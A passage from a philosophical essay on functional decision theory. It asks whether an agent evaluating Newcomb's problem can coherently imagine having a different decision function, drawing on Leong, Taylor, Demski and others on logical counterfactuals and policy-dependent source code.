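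The requirement that the forecast match fₙ is more open to dispute. Causal theorists will reject it, since they think the agent should hold the forecast fixed, but they already have a theory that yields two-boxing and have no use for FDT′. Anyone who wants FDT's verdicts does need the match. Yudkowsky and Soares want an FDT agent who imagines a different act to change whatever subjunctively depends on d to match, and nothing else. As long as her imagined situation meets that condition, they are willing to set aside for the moment how she manages "this feat of imagination". An FDT′ agent who could get a matching forecast by some coherent route would therefore seem to give them what they want. Levinstein and Soares leave room for this in *Cheating Death in Damascus* when they say that FDT needs a better theory of impossible suppositions "unless some other specification is forthcoming".

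Whether such a route exists depends on the third premise, that the forecast in the imagined situation is still a prediction of d. Without that premise, nothing connects the forecast to d, so it no longer matters that d cannot give a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares support it only with the remark that the predictor predicts the output of d. That is true of the actual situation, in which the agent has d, but the argument works only if it is also true in the imagined situation, where she has f₂. Their statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't settle this, because it mentions no function. In it, the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the forecast is that the agent will leave the other box behind. In the actual situation, forecasting what the agent will do is the same as forecasting what d outputs. We have to say which of the two the predictor was forecasting only when we imagine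 her with another function.

Kocurek finds a similar assumption behind FDT itself and calls it Counterfactual Robustness. On the reading that makes FDT's supposition impossible, the agent is certain that she would still have d whichever output she supposes her decision function to have. Schwarz similarly observes that Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed the agent's certainty that she follows FDT, and adds that they don't explain why. An FDT′ agent gives up this assumption about herself, since she imagines that she no longer has d. The objection brings back a version of it for the predictor, whose forecast still depends on d even though the agent facing the boxes no longer has d.

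The assumption is easy to overlook, partly because of how people quote the passage. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes it to show that FDT requires impossible suppositions, but omits the description of FDT′ and replaces "FDT′" with "[An FDT agent]". A reader of that version would not learn that Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing an alternative to FDT, or that their argument against it depends on an assumption.

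In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's calculator examples, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. The calculator is adding 6288 and 1048, and a second calculator in Tokyo is doing the same sum. If the Paris calculator had been one that subtracts, the scribe would have written 5240, but the Tokyo calculator would still have shown 7336. In the objection to FDT′, the predictor is like the Tokyo calculator and goes on computing the original function whatever machine is in Paris. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong takes the predictor to be more like the scribe, so that imagining a different "you" includes imagining a predictor who dealt with that "you". Yudkowsky and Soares do not argue for treating the predictor like the Tokyo calculator.

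## Whether the objection holds if the predictor examines a different agent

An agent who imagines having f₂ can also imagine that the predictor examined an agent with f₂. The imagined forecast is then about f₂, not d, and it matches f₂ because the predictor is accurate. If this is a fair way to imagine Newcomb's problem, the objection to FDT′ fails.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

We can check that this situation contains no hidden contradiction by writing Newcomb's problem as a computer program, since whatever happens when a program runs is possible. The derivation below is original, although a commenter called James suggested something similar under Schwarz's post in 2022. James compared the thought experiments of decision theory to the tests that programmers write for their code, and proposed turning each thought experiment into a program that takes a strategy and returns a score.

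The program N takes an agent's source code p and returns her winnings. As before, x is the information the agent has when she chooses.

1. Run p on x and record the output as the forecast.
2. Put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast is "one-box", and nothing if it is "two-box".
3. Run p on x again and treat the output as the agent's choice.
4. Return the money in whatever she took.

The predictor carries out the first two steps. It could instead analyse p without running it, provided the analysis gave the right answer. N accepts only programs that stop and output one of the two choices. This excludes, for example, a program that tries to find the forecast by running step 1 on its own code and then does the opposite, because it would call itself forever.

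Let p₁ be a program that computes f₁, and p₂ a program that computes f₂. When N runs on p₁, the forecast is "one-box", the box is full, and p₁ takes it, so N returns $1,000,000. When N runs on p₂, the forecast is "two-box" and the box is empty, so N returns $1,000. A programmer could write N and check both figures. Neither run involves d or requires a function to have an output that it doesn't have.

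A fallible predictor needs only a small change. If N reverses the forecast in one run out of a hundred, p₁ averages $990,000 and p₂ averages $11,000, which are FDT's figures. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) instead models a predictor with 75% accuracy as one that tosses a coin and simulates the agent only on tails. To be 75% accurate, the predictor must decide at random whether to fill the box after heads. On this model one-boxers average $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000, and again both figures come from possible events.

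Suppose an FDT′ agent faces the perfect predictor. Her source code, p_d, computes N(p₁) and N(p₂) and outputs whatever the better program outputs on x. In step 1, the predictor runs p_d, which calculates $1,000,000 for p₁ and $1,000 for p₂ and outputs "one-box", so the predictor fills the box. In step 3, p_d does the same calculation and outputs "one-box" again, so the agent leaves with the $1,000,000 that she calculated for p₁.

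### Whom the predictor would have examined

N uses p twice, once for the forecast and once for the choice. To see where Yudkowsky and Soares would object, separate the two uses. Let N(p, r) be the version in which the predictor runs r and the agent runs p:

| | Predictor runs p₁ | Predictor runs p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs p₁ | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent runs p₂ | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, an FDT′ agent who replaces only herself changes p, the procedure she runs, but leaves r, the procedure the predictor examined, at p_d. The prediction is then the same for both options, so the two-boxing procedure p₂ always yields $1,000 more. If she imagines that the predictor examined her replacement, she changes p and r together and compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing.

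Yudkowsky and Soares want the forecast to match the replacement, as it does in that second comparison, but they also leave r at p_d. Treating r as a constant makes this match impossible, because for at least one replacement, p_d would have to produce an output that it doesn't produce.

What actually happens can't tell us whether imagining a different agent should also change which decision procedure the predictor examined. The actual agent runs p_d and the predictor examined p_d, so the winnings are N(p_d, p_d) on either view. The two views disagree only about what would have happened if a different agent had been there, which is an ordinary question about how the predictor works. For example, a border guard would have checked a different passport if a different traveller had come.

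The usual story seems to favour FDT′ on this question. In Neal's version, the predictor examines each person who enters a facility, and the boxes are then ready before that person starts to deliberate. Neal also requires that the participants include people who make each choice. If someone with f₂ had walked in, the predictor would have examined someone with f₂. The same is true of a predictor who scans brains or reads source code, as long as the brain or code belongs to the agent about to choose.

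This doesn't prove that one-boxing is rational. N starts before the predictor has examined anyone, and a causal theorist would rather start the program after step 2, with the contents of the box as a second input. Two-boxing then returns $1,000 more whatever the box contains. Schwarz similarly says that causal theorists will regard the winnings as depending on the contents of the box as well as on the agent's behaviour. He also told James that somebody has to decide what counts as passing the test. But a theorist who already wants FDT's figures can get them from N without supposing that any function has a different output.

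### Agents who choose their innards

Anna Salamon described agents of this kind in *Decision theory* (2009), eight years before the FDT paper appeared. Salamon asks which part of a causal diagram an agent should set by hand when she considers her options. A causal agent sets her act, while what Salamon calls an "innards" agent sets the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions. In Newcomb's problem, the innards agent reasons that one-boxing circuitry would have led the predictor, who scanned her brain, to put the million in the box. She therefore "chooses" such circuitry, in the sense that she acts as it would make her act.

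An innards agent supposes nothing impossible, because her circuitry could have been different. Salamon distinguishes her from an agent who sets the output of an abstract computation, as in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. Both agents one-box, but they can choose differently against an opponent who reasons as they do and has never examined their brains. That problem belongs with the discussion of copies.

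MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give a more formal version. Their diagram of Newcomb's problem contains a variable for the agent's decision rule, with one arrow to her decision and another to the predictor's way of forecasting. The expected utility of a rule is

E[U | do(rule = f)]

where E is the average over possible outcomes and U is the agent's utility. Setting the rule changes the forecast and the act together.

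They interpret FDT as making this intervention in a diagram of logical dependencies, but nobody yet has a general method for drawing such diagrams. The same intervention in an ordinary causal diagram also favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. They call the resulting theory updateless causal decision theory, and say one can get the probabilities it needs by assigning decision rules to agents at random and observing what happens. This doesn't require supposing anything mathematically impossible. One could install f₁ in 500 agents and f₂ in another 500 before the predictor meets any of them, and then count their money. The first group should average about $990,000 and the second about $11,000.

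Schwarz makes an even simpler suggestion, that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses some act A. This is a centred proposition, meaning that it is about who and where the thinker is as well as about the world. It is contingent, since some possible agents do choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter.

Schwarz's supposition covers every program that outputs A on x. In Newcomb's problem they all earn the same amount, so the agent needn't decide which one she is imagining. In other problems the choice among them matters a great deal. Schwarz is hardly partisan here, since he thinks that taking both boxes is the rational choice.

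*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* comes closest to N's two-part replacement. Leong calls an imagined world a raw counterfactual if it is consistent throughout, including the agent's past and the prediction. To construct one, he looks for a function that gives the desired output but is otherwise similar to the agent's, and substitutes it into every process linked to her decision. In Newcomb's problem, he substitutes it into both the agent and the predictor's model.

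Philosophers evaluated dispositions and plans well before FDT. Schwarz lists David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory as forerunners of FDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit Gauthier with proposing that agents should choose whole policies, and mention a similar procedure by Christopher Meacham. On this approach, as MacDermott and colleagues explain, the agent does what she would ideally have committed to do beforehand. She can coherently imagine having made another plan, and a predictor who responds to plans would have responded to that one. FDT′ extends the idea from plans she might have made to functions she might have had.

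### What "my decision function" refers to

Suppose a Spanish runner wins a race, and someone remarks that the winner might have been French. The remark could mean that this particular runner might have had another nationality, or that a French runner might have won instead. Philosophers call the first reading de re and the second de dicto. Here they are called the fixed reading and the descriptive reading.

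Kocurek's two ways of reading "my decision function" follow the same pattern. On the fixed reading, the phrase always names d, so FDT's supposition is impossible. On the descriptive reading, the agent can make the supposition true by imagining that she has f₂. According to Kocurek, the descriptive reading is arguably enough for FDT's recommendations in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus.

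Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly choose the fixed reading. Their agent asks what would happen "if this very decision process produced a different conclusion", which they contrast with asking what would happen if she used another process. But their paper also uses the descriptive reading, for example when they recommend being "the kind of agent" who refuses to pay blackmailers.

Notation can make the fixed reading look inevitable. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) calls an agent's decision function f and supposes that f(x) = b. He argues that an agent who considers another act c must then ask what would happen if f(x) = c, although this is "physically and logically impossible". This conclusion follows only because f always names the same function. Topper also observes that the world must have been different to lead to c, and one difference could be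 that the agent had a function other than f.

Counterfactual Robustness, the assumption that Kocurek finds behind FDT, would force an agent back to the fixed reading. Let d̂ (read "d-hat") mean "the decision function I have", on the descriptive reading. As before, P(B ‖ A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A. In the notation used so far, the condition has two parts, which must hold for every act a:

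P(d̂ = d ‖ d̂(x) = a) = 1

P(d̂ = d ‖ d(x) = a) = 1

The first part says that if the agent supposes that the function she has outputs a, she remains certain that this function is d. The second says that if she supposes that d outputs a, she remains certain that d is the function she has. Under these conditions, the two readings collapse into one:

1. The agent supposes that d̂(x) = "two-box". Whatever she supposes is certain under that supposition.
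2. By the first part of the condition, she is also certain that d̂ = d.
3. She is therefore certain that d(x) = "two-box", which is impossible if d in fact outputs "one-box".
4. By the second part, supposing that d(x) = "two-box" likewise makes her certain that d̂(x) = "two-box".
5. Each supposition makes the other certain, so they lead to the same probabilities for everything else, including the contents of the box.

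The last step treats suppositions that guarantee each other as interchangeable, a rule Kocurek considers modest. The condition is less modest because, as Kocurek points out, it violates the philosopher Daniel Nolan's principle that, roughly, every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world is. In step 1, the agent could have considered a possible world in which she has f₂, but the condition requires her to consider a world in which d contradicts itself instead.

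Few people satisfy this condition, since most don't know which decision function they have. But Kocurek suggests that someone might learn hers through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or might be so convinced by the arguments for a theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. Kocurek also thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents, which might be able to read their own source code. Researchers developed FDT partly for such agents.

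The convinced theorist seems the stronger case, at least for the second part of the condition. If she supposes that her favourite theory recommends two-boxing, she may well expect to keep following it. It is less clear that she satisfies the first part, because if she supposes only that she takes both boxes as a result of her own deliberation, she might reasonably conclude that she has abandoned the theory.

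Knowing one's own code is not enough for either part. It makes P(d̂ = d) equal to 1, but the condition concerns the probability that d̂ = d under a supposition. A woman who is certain that she caught her train still sets that fact aside when she supposes that she missed it. An agent who has read her source code can set aside what she learned from it in the same way.

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) develops this idea for a robot that reads its source code, finds that it is program A, and then takes action X. Later the robot wonders what would have happened if it had taken action Y. A returns X given the robot's observations, so a world in which A returns Y given those observations is incoherent. Taylor answers that if the robot had taken Y, its policy, and therefore its code, would have been different, and it would not have read that its code was A. She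 calls this policy-dependent source code.

N can accommodate robots like this if it gives each program its own listing along with x. The agent who runs p₂ then reads p₂, and the predictor allows for that in its forecast. An FDT′ agent who wants to copy p₁ must remember that p₁ would have been reading a different listing, but the payoffs remain well defined.

This also helps with a problem described in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which examines agents that are part of the world they reason about. If such an agent knows its own source code and reasons perfectly, it should know what it will do before it does it. If its code is held fixed, considering any other act then means supposing something impossible. Taylor argues that an agent with policy-dependent source code can prove that program A returns X and still evaluate Y, because if it took Y it would not be running A. Taylor concedes that the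 theory is not well worked out, and much depends on which other program the agent imagines.

### From the best function to the best act

So far, the FDT′ agent has learned only that agents with f₁ do well. She has d, and the most she can do is to copy what f₁ outputs. Copying will earn her f₁'s winnings if the problem meets a condition:

If p and q have the same output on x, then N(p) = N(q).

Newcomb's problem meets the condition that payoffs depend only on behaviour, because the forecast and the choice are both the output of p on x. When p_d copies p₁, both therefore receive the same payoff in N.

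This condition is easy to miss in James's version of the idea. If a thought experiment takes a strategy as its input, two agents with the same strategy automatically get the same score. If it takes source code instead, we have to check whether they do.

The alphabetical predictor, who rewards only agents that follow the alphabetical rule, fails the check. An FDT′ agent reasons coherently and correctly that an agent with this rule does best, but this doesn't show her what to choose herself. Copying that agent's choice gains her nothing, because she still makes it by searching through F.

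Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for how they decide. They argue that an agent controls what she outputs but not which procedure she implements. An FDT agent would also get nothing from the alphabetical predictor, and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT is superior covers only fair problems. So on this point FDT′ is no worse off than FDT.

The payoffs must also depend on behaviour in the problem the agent is facing. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to agents who would two-box if they ever faced Newcomb's problem. An agent who meets the mind reader gains nothing by copying a two-boxer's behaviour in the conversation unless she is also disposed to copy it in Newcomb's problem.

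A comment under Salamon's post describes a less obvious failure. In its example, the predictor looks only at a dot on each person's forehead. A red dot has always gone with a brain fault that makes people answer "one box!" to every question. People with a blue dot have working brains and have always taken both boxes. The commenter thinks every theory in the post would correctly tell an agent with a blue dot to take both boxes.

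An innards agent might get this wrong. If the fault causes the red dot, then when she imagines having faulty circuitry, she should also imagine a red dot and a full box, worth $1,000,000. So she copies the faulty brain's choice and takes one box. But copying the choice doesn't change her dot, which is still blue. The box is empty, and she has given up $1,000. Before she acts on the comparison, she needs to check whether the other agent succeeded because of something she can copy.

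Leong shows that the condition, taken literally, excludes some problems that seem fair. In his example, a program's reward depends on whether it outputs A or B and on whether it answers quickly or slowly, so two programs with the same output can earn different amounts. But an agent may still be able to calculate all four rewards quickly, and then either answer at once or wait. Leong calls such a problem fair in a limited sense, because some program can work out the best option and still qualify for it.

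To see how this limits FDT′, suppose that an answer is fast if it comes within one second, and that the rewards are:

| | Outputs A | Outputs B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | $100 | $40 |
| Slow | $20 | $60 |

If the agent can search F in a third of a second, she finds that the best program is a fast one that outputs A, so she outputs A at once and earns $100. If the search takes her two seconds, she reaches the same conclusion and outputs A, but she earns only $20 because she is too late to act as the fast program would. Outputting B at that point would have earned her $60.

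The agent can avoid the mistake by counting speed as part of behaviour and excluding from F any program whose speed she could not match. More generally, the payoffs must depend only on features that she can still copy after she finishes searching. Leong adds that this gets harder for an AI that must handle many kinds of problem, check its calculations or reconsider its philosophical assumptions, since all of these take time.

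### Forecasts about d in particular

Some predictors forecast the output of d itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right about those cases. For example, a predictor might keep a printout of p_d and never examine visitors. It fills the box if p_d outputs "one-box" on x, whoever the visitor is. One day the visitor happens to be the agent who has d, and she knows about the printout.

Here r is a constant, because the predictor would have consulted the same printout if someone with f₂ had come instead. The FDT′ agent doesn't need to know the forecast, since f₂ earns $1,000 more than f₁ either way. So she copies f₂ and takes both boxes. But this means p_d outputs "two-box", so the box is empty and she gets $1,000. If d had output "one-box", she would have had $1,000,000. She cannot discover this by imagining other visitors, and has to ask what would follow if d had a different output.

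The payoffs do depend only on the visitor's behaviour, once the printout is given. But the predictor and the visitor both use d, and replacing the visitor changes it only in the visitor. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harsher game, in which someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, though other agents may win it. An FDT′ agent in her place would look for a function whose output differed from her own, but as soon as she copied that function, her copy would do the same, so no theory could help her. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to Fiona and admit that they have no principled, general way to turn it into an equivalent game for another agent.

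The forecast can also seem to be about d merely because the agent imagines the replacement too late. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has obtained an AI agent's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to deactivate it, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code and before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

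Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent would not use this chance to make itself refuse. The researcher is studying the original code, and the agent believes that nothing it does now affects what that code would do. Even a causal agent that chooses whole policies would pay. Like the visitor with the printout, it imagines changing itself while the researcher's copy stays the same.

But the researcher's copy is a copy of whatever code the agent started with, so the agent could imagine having started with different code. We can write the problem as a program whose input is the original code. The researcher works out what that code will do, including how it will rewrite itself. An agent whose original code would pay loses $100 million, and one whose original code would rewrite itself to refuse loses nothing. Both outcomes belong to possible histories. An agent who imagines the replacement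 happening before the theft can therefore see why it should refuse, without supposing that its actual code does anything different.

A forecast that the agent already knows is harder to handle. In the standard problem, the forecast is fixed but unknown, and she can consistently imagine a past in which it was different. If the predictor instead announces it before she chooses, the source code p may no longer determine the winnings. If an agent always does what the predictor announces, either announcement would be accurate, so she may leave with $1,000,000 or with $1,000. *Embedded Agency* notes that the predictor can control such an agent by choosing which accurate forecast to share. If an agent always does the opposite, no announcement is accurate.

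Even for agents who ignore the announcement, the comparison no longer matches what the deliberating agent knows. Suppose a perfect predictor has told her that the forecast was "one-box". An agent with f₂ who ignores announcements is possible, but the predictor would have told that agent "two-box". If our agent holds fixed what she has heard, the forecast is still "one-box", and taking both boxes gains her $1,000. To get FDT's answer, she has to evaluate f₂ as though she had heard nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of reasoning, saying that if her action were different, she might have made different observations. An FDT′ agent can agree with them without supposing anything impossible, but she still needs a reason to base her choice on a situation she knows she is not in.

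## Which different agent to imagine

To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT′ agent has to imagine a two-boxer, and there are many possible ones. One takes everything on offer out of habit. Another reasons exactly as she does but makes an exception for this problem. In Newcomb's problem she can imagine either, because N pays every two-boxer $1,000. But the two may earn very different amounts if she will face another choice afterwards, or if the predictor is better at spotting habits than exceptions. FDT′ therefore needs a rule for choosing which agent to imagine. Chris Leong and Jessica Taylor have each worked out part of one.

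### Erasing what rules the alternative out

Leong begins by criticizing how causal decision theory evaluates actions an agent doesn't take. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. A causal agent who defects evaluates cooperation by imagining that she is a defector until the moment of choice and then, as *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* puts it, "magically" cooperates. Leong calls this a decision counterfactual and considers it a useful approximation. A consistent counterfactual would also change her past, so that she had been a cooperator all along. Nobody has the data to work this out for a real person, and the payoffs would usually be the same anyway. In Newcomb's problem the payoffs differ, because the past that changes includes the predictor's examination of her.

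In such cases Leong falls back on raw counterfactuals, in which a similar function f′ replaces the agent's own function f throughout. He does not specify how f′ resembles f, and refers only to "certain as of yet unstated similarities".

This isn't enough if the person doing the imagining knows exactly how the agent decides, because then only one choice is consistent with what she knows. The same may be true if she knows only that the agent maximizes utility, since a maximizer has only one possible choice unless two options tie. Leong's remedy, erasure, is to set aside some of this knowledge until more than one choice is possible.

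Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that d outputs "one-box". Leong's method then goes as follows:

1. List what is known: the rules, the payoffs, the predictor's method, and the fact that the agent has d.
2. Erase the fact that she has d, and anything else that would reveal her choice. Keep the rest.
3. For one-boxing, d itself will do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing, the box is full, and she gets $1,000,000.
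4. For two-boxing, find an f′ that outputs "two-box" on x. Put it in the agent and in the predictor's model of her. The forecast is then two-boxing, the box is empty, and she gets $1,000.
5. Choose the act with the higher payoff, which is one-boxing.

An outside observer can skip the second step. Leong distinguishes the observer's question, "What decision maximises utility?", from the question of what decision maximizes utility for a utility maximizer. The observer has nothing to erase, because the observer knows only the problem description, which fits both one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent who has read her own source code has to erase what she learned from it, and if she can see into the boxes before she chooses, she may also have to erase what she saw.

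### When a second choice follows

Erasing everything about how the agent decides does no harm in Newcomb's problem, where only her choice of boxes affects what she gets. Leong gives an example in which it does. After one-boxing, the agent may choose between $1,000 and $2,000. After two-boxing, she may choose between nothing and $10 million. (Leong uses a version in which she can see the million, but the same difficulty arises when she can't.) If a perfect predictor forecasts only her choice of boxes, her total winnings are:

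| | Then takes the smaller sum | Then takes the larger sum |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $10,001,000 |

An agent who likes money should take both boxes and then the $10 million. But if she erases everything about how she decides, the two-boxers she imagines include some who turn down the $10 million, so she can't give two-boxing a single value. If she instead remembers that she maximizes utility, she can work out that she will two-box, so she can't consistently imagine one-boxing.

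With slightly different sums, imagining the wrong two-boxer would cost her $499,000. Suppose the larger prize after two-boxing is $1.5 million. An agent who will take that prize earns $1,501,000 by two-boxing and $1,002,000 by one-boxing. But if she imagines replacement agents who are equally likely to take either of the later sums, two-boxing seems to be worth only $751,000 and one-boxing $1,001,500, so she would take one box.

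Leong proposes to "collapse" the decisions into one and compare policies. In his example, a policy specifies how many boxes to take, which sum to take after one-boxing, and which to take after two-boxing. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, and each has exactly one payoff. The agent can now safely forget that she is a maximizer, because each policy already includes the later choices. Two policies tie for the highest payoff, $10,001,000. They differ only in which sum she would take after one-boxing, a choice she never faces because both policies two-box.

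If the agent considers policies, she no longer has to decide which two-boxer resembles her, provided that the policy determines everything that affects the payoffs. She has to know whether it does before she erases any information. Leong wants her to forget only information that doesn't affect the outcome, but the fact that she is a maximizer seems irrelevant to the outcome until someone mentions the second choice. He describes his scheme as informal and leaves open when suitable erasures exist and how to find them.

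One commenter on Taylor's essay on the subject considers this kind of freedom acceptable for work on AI safety. To work out whether the floor would have been dry if a vase had not broken, a machine must delete the broken vase from its list of facts, and its designer can decide what else to delete. This may be good enough when the designer knows in advance which problems the machine will face, but a machine that meets an unfamiliar problem needs a rule for choosing the deletions itself.

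### Reading different code

Suppose a robot reads its own code, A, and takes action X. Taylor proposes that if it had taken action Y instead, it would have had different code and would have read that code. This removes the contradiction because the imagined robot no longer has A. Taylor came to prefer this proposal to her earlier view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

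It is tempting to picture a robot that reads A and then does Y, but no robot that reads its code correctly could do this:

1. A returns X for a robot that has read A.
2. So if a robot's policy includes "on reading A, do Y", its code is not A. Call its code B.
3. A robot with code B reads B.
4. What it does next depends on its policy for reading B, which might be X or Y.

The instruction for reading A therefore never takes effect. To imagine a robot that actually does Y, we need some code B with the policy "on reading B, do Y".

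Suppose the robot reads its code at nine and chooses at noon. If it had chosen Y, it would have read something else at nine. We ordinarily assume that what an agent sees by nine depends only on what it did before nine, an assumption that Taylor calls linear interactive causality. Her proposal violates this assumption, and she regards that as the main problem because it makes decisions harder to analyse.

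This requires no backward causation, because the code existed before nine and explains both what the robot read and what it chose. In Newcomb's problem, an agent's decision function likewise explains both the forecast and her choice. Taylor similarly compares learning that one's code is A to learning that a predictor expects one to do whatever A outputs. When the robot compares policies, it imagines reading different code, much as an agent in Newcomb's problem would imagine a different forecast.

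### The smallest edit

Taylor's proposal does not determine which code the robot should imagine in place of A. Taylor agreed when another commenter raised this, but wrote that the choice doesn't matter in most decision problems and that one can assume a family of programs in some others. She conceded that this still leaves theoretical problems.

Darmani suggested the most definite rule in *All of Darmani's Comments + Replies*, which is to imagine code A′ that is identical to A except that it returns Y in the situation at hand. The idea comes from Pearl's work on counterfactuals, which compares the actual world with a twin that has the same background conditions. Taylor accepted the rule as a way to carry out her proposal while changing the code as little as possible. A robot with A′ will read A′ rather than A, so reading A′ must trigger the exception.

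The smallest edit also specifies how the imagined agent should resemble the real one, which Leong left unstated. In his example with the $10 million prize, a money-maximizing agent can imagine taking one box as an exception and then choosing as she normally would. She then takes the $2,000, for a total of $1,002,000. If she imagines taking both boxes instead, she then takes the $10 million. She can compare the two options correctly without listing all eight policies.

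But a replacement that differs from the agent in only one line of code may succeed in a way she can't copy. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem follows the main line of reasoning in each agent's code and ignores special cases. Few agents have special cases, so this predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent whose code A outputs "one-box" considers A′, which adds a special case for two-boxing. The predictor would overlook the special case and fill the opaque box, so an agent with A′ would leave with $1,001,000. Imagining the smallest edit therefore favours two-boxing. However, an agent who two-boxes because of this calculation does so through her main line of reasoning, not a special case. The predictor has followed that reasoning, so she finds the opaque box empty.

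Taylor similarly worried that many ways of changing the code, including inserting special cases, are "stupid", and that an agent who relied on them might do badly in Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which a troll destroys a bridge if someone crosses it for a bad reason. If an agent crosses because of a stray line of code, the troll destroys the bridge, but a sensible agent can learn little from this about what would happen if it crossed.

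### Where the other agent came from

The researcher Abram Demski asked Taylor whether the proposal only moves the contradiction further back. If programmers wrote A, imagining that the robot they built has B is no more consistent than imagining that A returned Y. Taylor answered that the change has to extend to the programmers. A robot that found it had B should expect to learn that they had written B, and that something had led them to do so.

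The explanation has to stop somewhere, and Taylor listed several possibilities: different initial conditions, different laws of physics, different random events, or different "indexical facts", which are facts about who or where one is. For example, if the world contains robots of both kinds, the robot can imagine being one of the other kind without changing anything in the world's history. Because all of these differences are at least possible, Taylor thought a theory of policy-dependent source code more likely to succeed than a theory of impossible suppositions.

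Demski's more damaging objection is that a world with a different history may also differ in ways that should not affect the decision. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a left path, which always pays $10, and a right path, which always pays $5. It should learn to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a robot that has had the same long experience and goes right anyway. Such a robot is so odd that it probably comes from a very different world, perhaps one in which the right path usually pays $100. If so, going right looks like the better choice.

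Demski strengthened the objection with a series of "exception" agents. The Nth agent is programmed to go left, except that after at least N turns it goes right if no more than 1/N of its turns so far have been to the right. Demski supposed that the worlds that produce such agents have unusually variable rewards, so that about one in ten is far better than anything the real robot could achieve. As the robot considers larger values of N, it should find an agent in one of these lucky worlds by around N = 10.

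Suppose the lucky agent is number 10. The real robot first goes left ten times. No more than a tenth of its turns have been to the right, so the lucky agent would now go right, and the robot copies it. After 11 turns the share of right turns is 1/11, still below a tenth, so the robot goes right again. The share is now 2/12, so the robot goes left through turn 20, when the share has fallen to exactly a tenth. It goes right again on turn 21 and on every tenth turn after that.

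In the first 100 turns, the robot goes right 10 times and earns $950. It could have earned $1,000 by always going left. If the lucky agent had been number 2, the robot would have gone right about half the time.

When the right path pays only $5, the robot doesn't count this as evidence against the lucky world, because Taylor wanted her agents to choose a policy without revising it in light of what they observe, although they could go on learning mathematical facts. Demski admitted to "playing fast and loose" with how such a robot would reason, and a detailed version of the theory might avoid the mistake. As the theory stands, though, the robot takes the same turns as the lucky agent without having its luck. A person with a blue dot on her forehead makes the same mistake if she one-boxes because people with red dots find full boxes.

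Taylor replied that an impossible supposition is stranger still. Suppose the robot believes that its goal is to maximize U, a quantity that goes up whenever it turns left. If it considers going right, it must imagine that going right maximizes U, that it is maximizing something else, or that it isn't a maximizer. Taylor argued that anyone who holds the code fixed and changes its output is imagining that going right maximizes U, the hardest of the three to make sense of. It is much easier to imagine that the robot was never a pure maximizer. If it plans to go right on the hundredth turn, it should expect to learn this from reading its code.

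This may be the best account of what such a robot would be like, but the robot can't use it to work out the reward for taking the right path. The FDT agent supposes something impossible, yet she can keep the reward at $5 because her diagram has no arrow from the output of d to the reward. Taylor's robot imagines something possible and then has to ask how it came about, which gives it information about the rest of the world, including the rewards.

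Taylor partly accepted this. She wrote that a robot with a complicated utility function probably came about differently from one with a simple utility function, so each odd choice is evidence about the robot's origins. She compared this with the smoking lesion problem and expected her proposal to have much in common with EDT, although she wasn't sure she had the right concepts for the comparison.

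To evaluate smoking, an agent imagines having a decision function that outputs "smoke". If she asks how she would have come to have this function, the likely answer is that she has the lesion. With the earlier figures, her expected payoff is then $11,000 from smoking and $990,000 from abstaining, so she abstains even though smoking is harmless. Demski ended the exchange more sympathetic to the proposal but still expected it to fail because of the exception agents. Taylor later wrote that policy-dependent source code worked less well than she had thought.

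The agent can avoid these mistakes by imagining a change to her decision function and everything that follows from it, while leaving its causes alone, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they set a decision rule by hand. The forecast in Newcomb's problem changes because it follows from her function, while the lesion and the reward for going right stay the same because they don't. But nothing in the world she imagines explains why the robot has B when its programmers wrote A.

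### Acting differently in a deterministic world

Philosophers know this gap from the debate about determinism. If the world is deterministic, its initial conditions and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, considers someone in such a world who chooses option a, and lists four claims that all seem plausible:

1. If she had not chosen a, no law of nature would have been broken.
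2. If she had not chosen a, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If she had not chosen a, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would each have been the case, then anything that follows from them together would also have been the case.

These claims can't all be true. According to the first two, the actual laws and initial conditions would both still have held. Together these entail everything that actually happens, so by the fourth claim, everything that is actually true would still have been true. This contradicts the third claim.

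David Lewis gives up the first claim. He holds that if she had chosen differently, there would have been a "miracle", a small violation of the actual laws, and only the very recent past would have been different. Cian Dorr gives up the second and holds that the past would have been different all the way back to the initial conditions. An agent who imagines a change in her decision function but not in its causes follows something like Lewis's approach, while tracing the change back through the programmers is closer to Dorr's.

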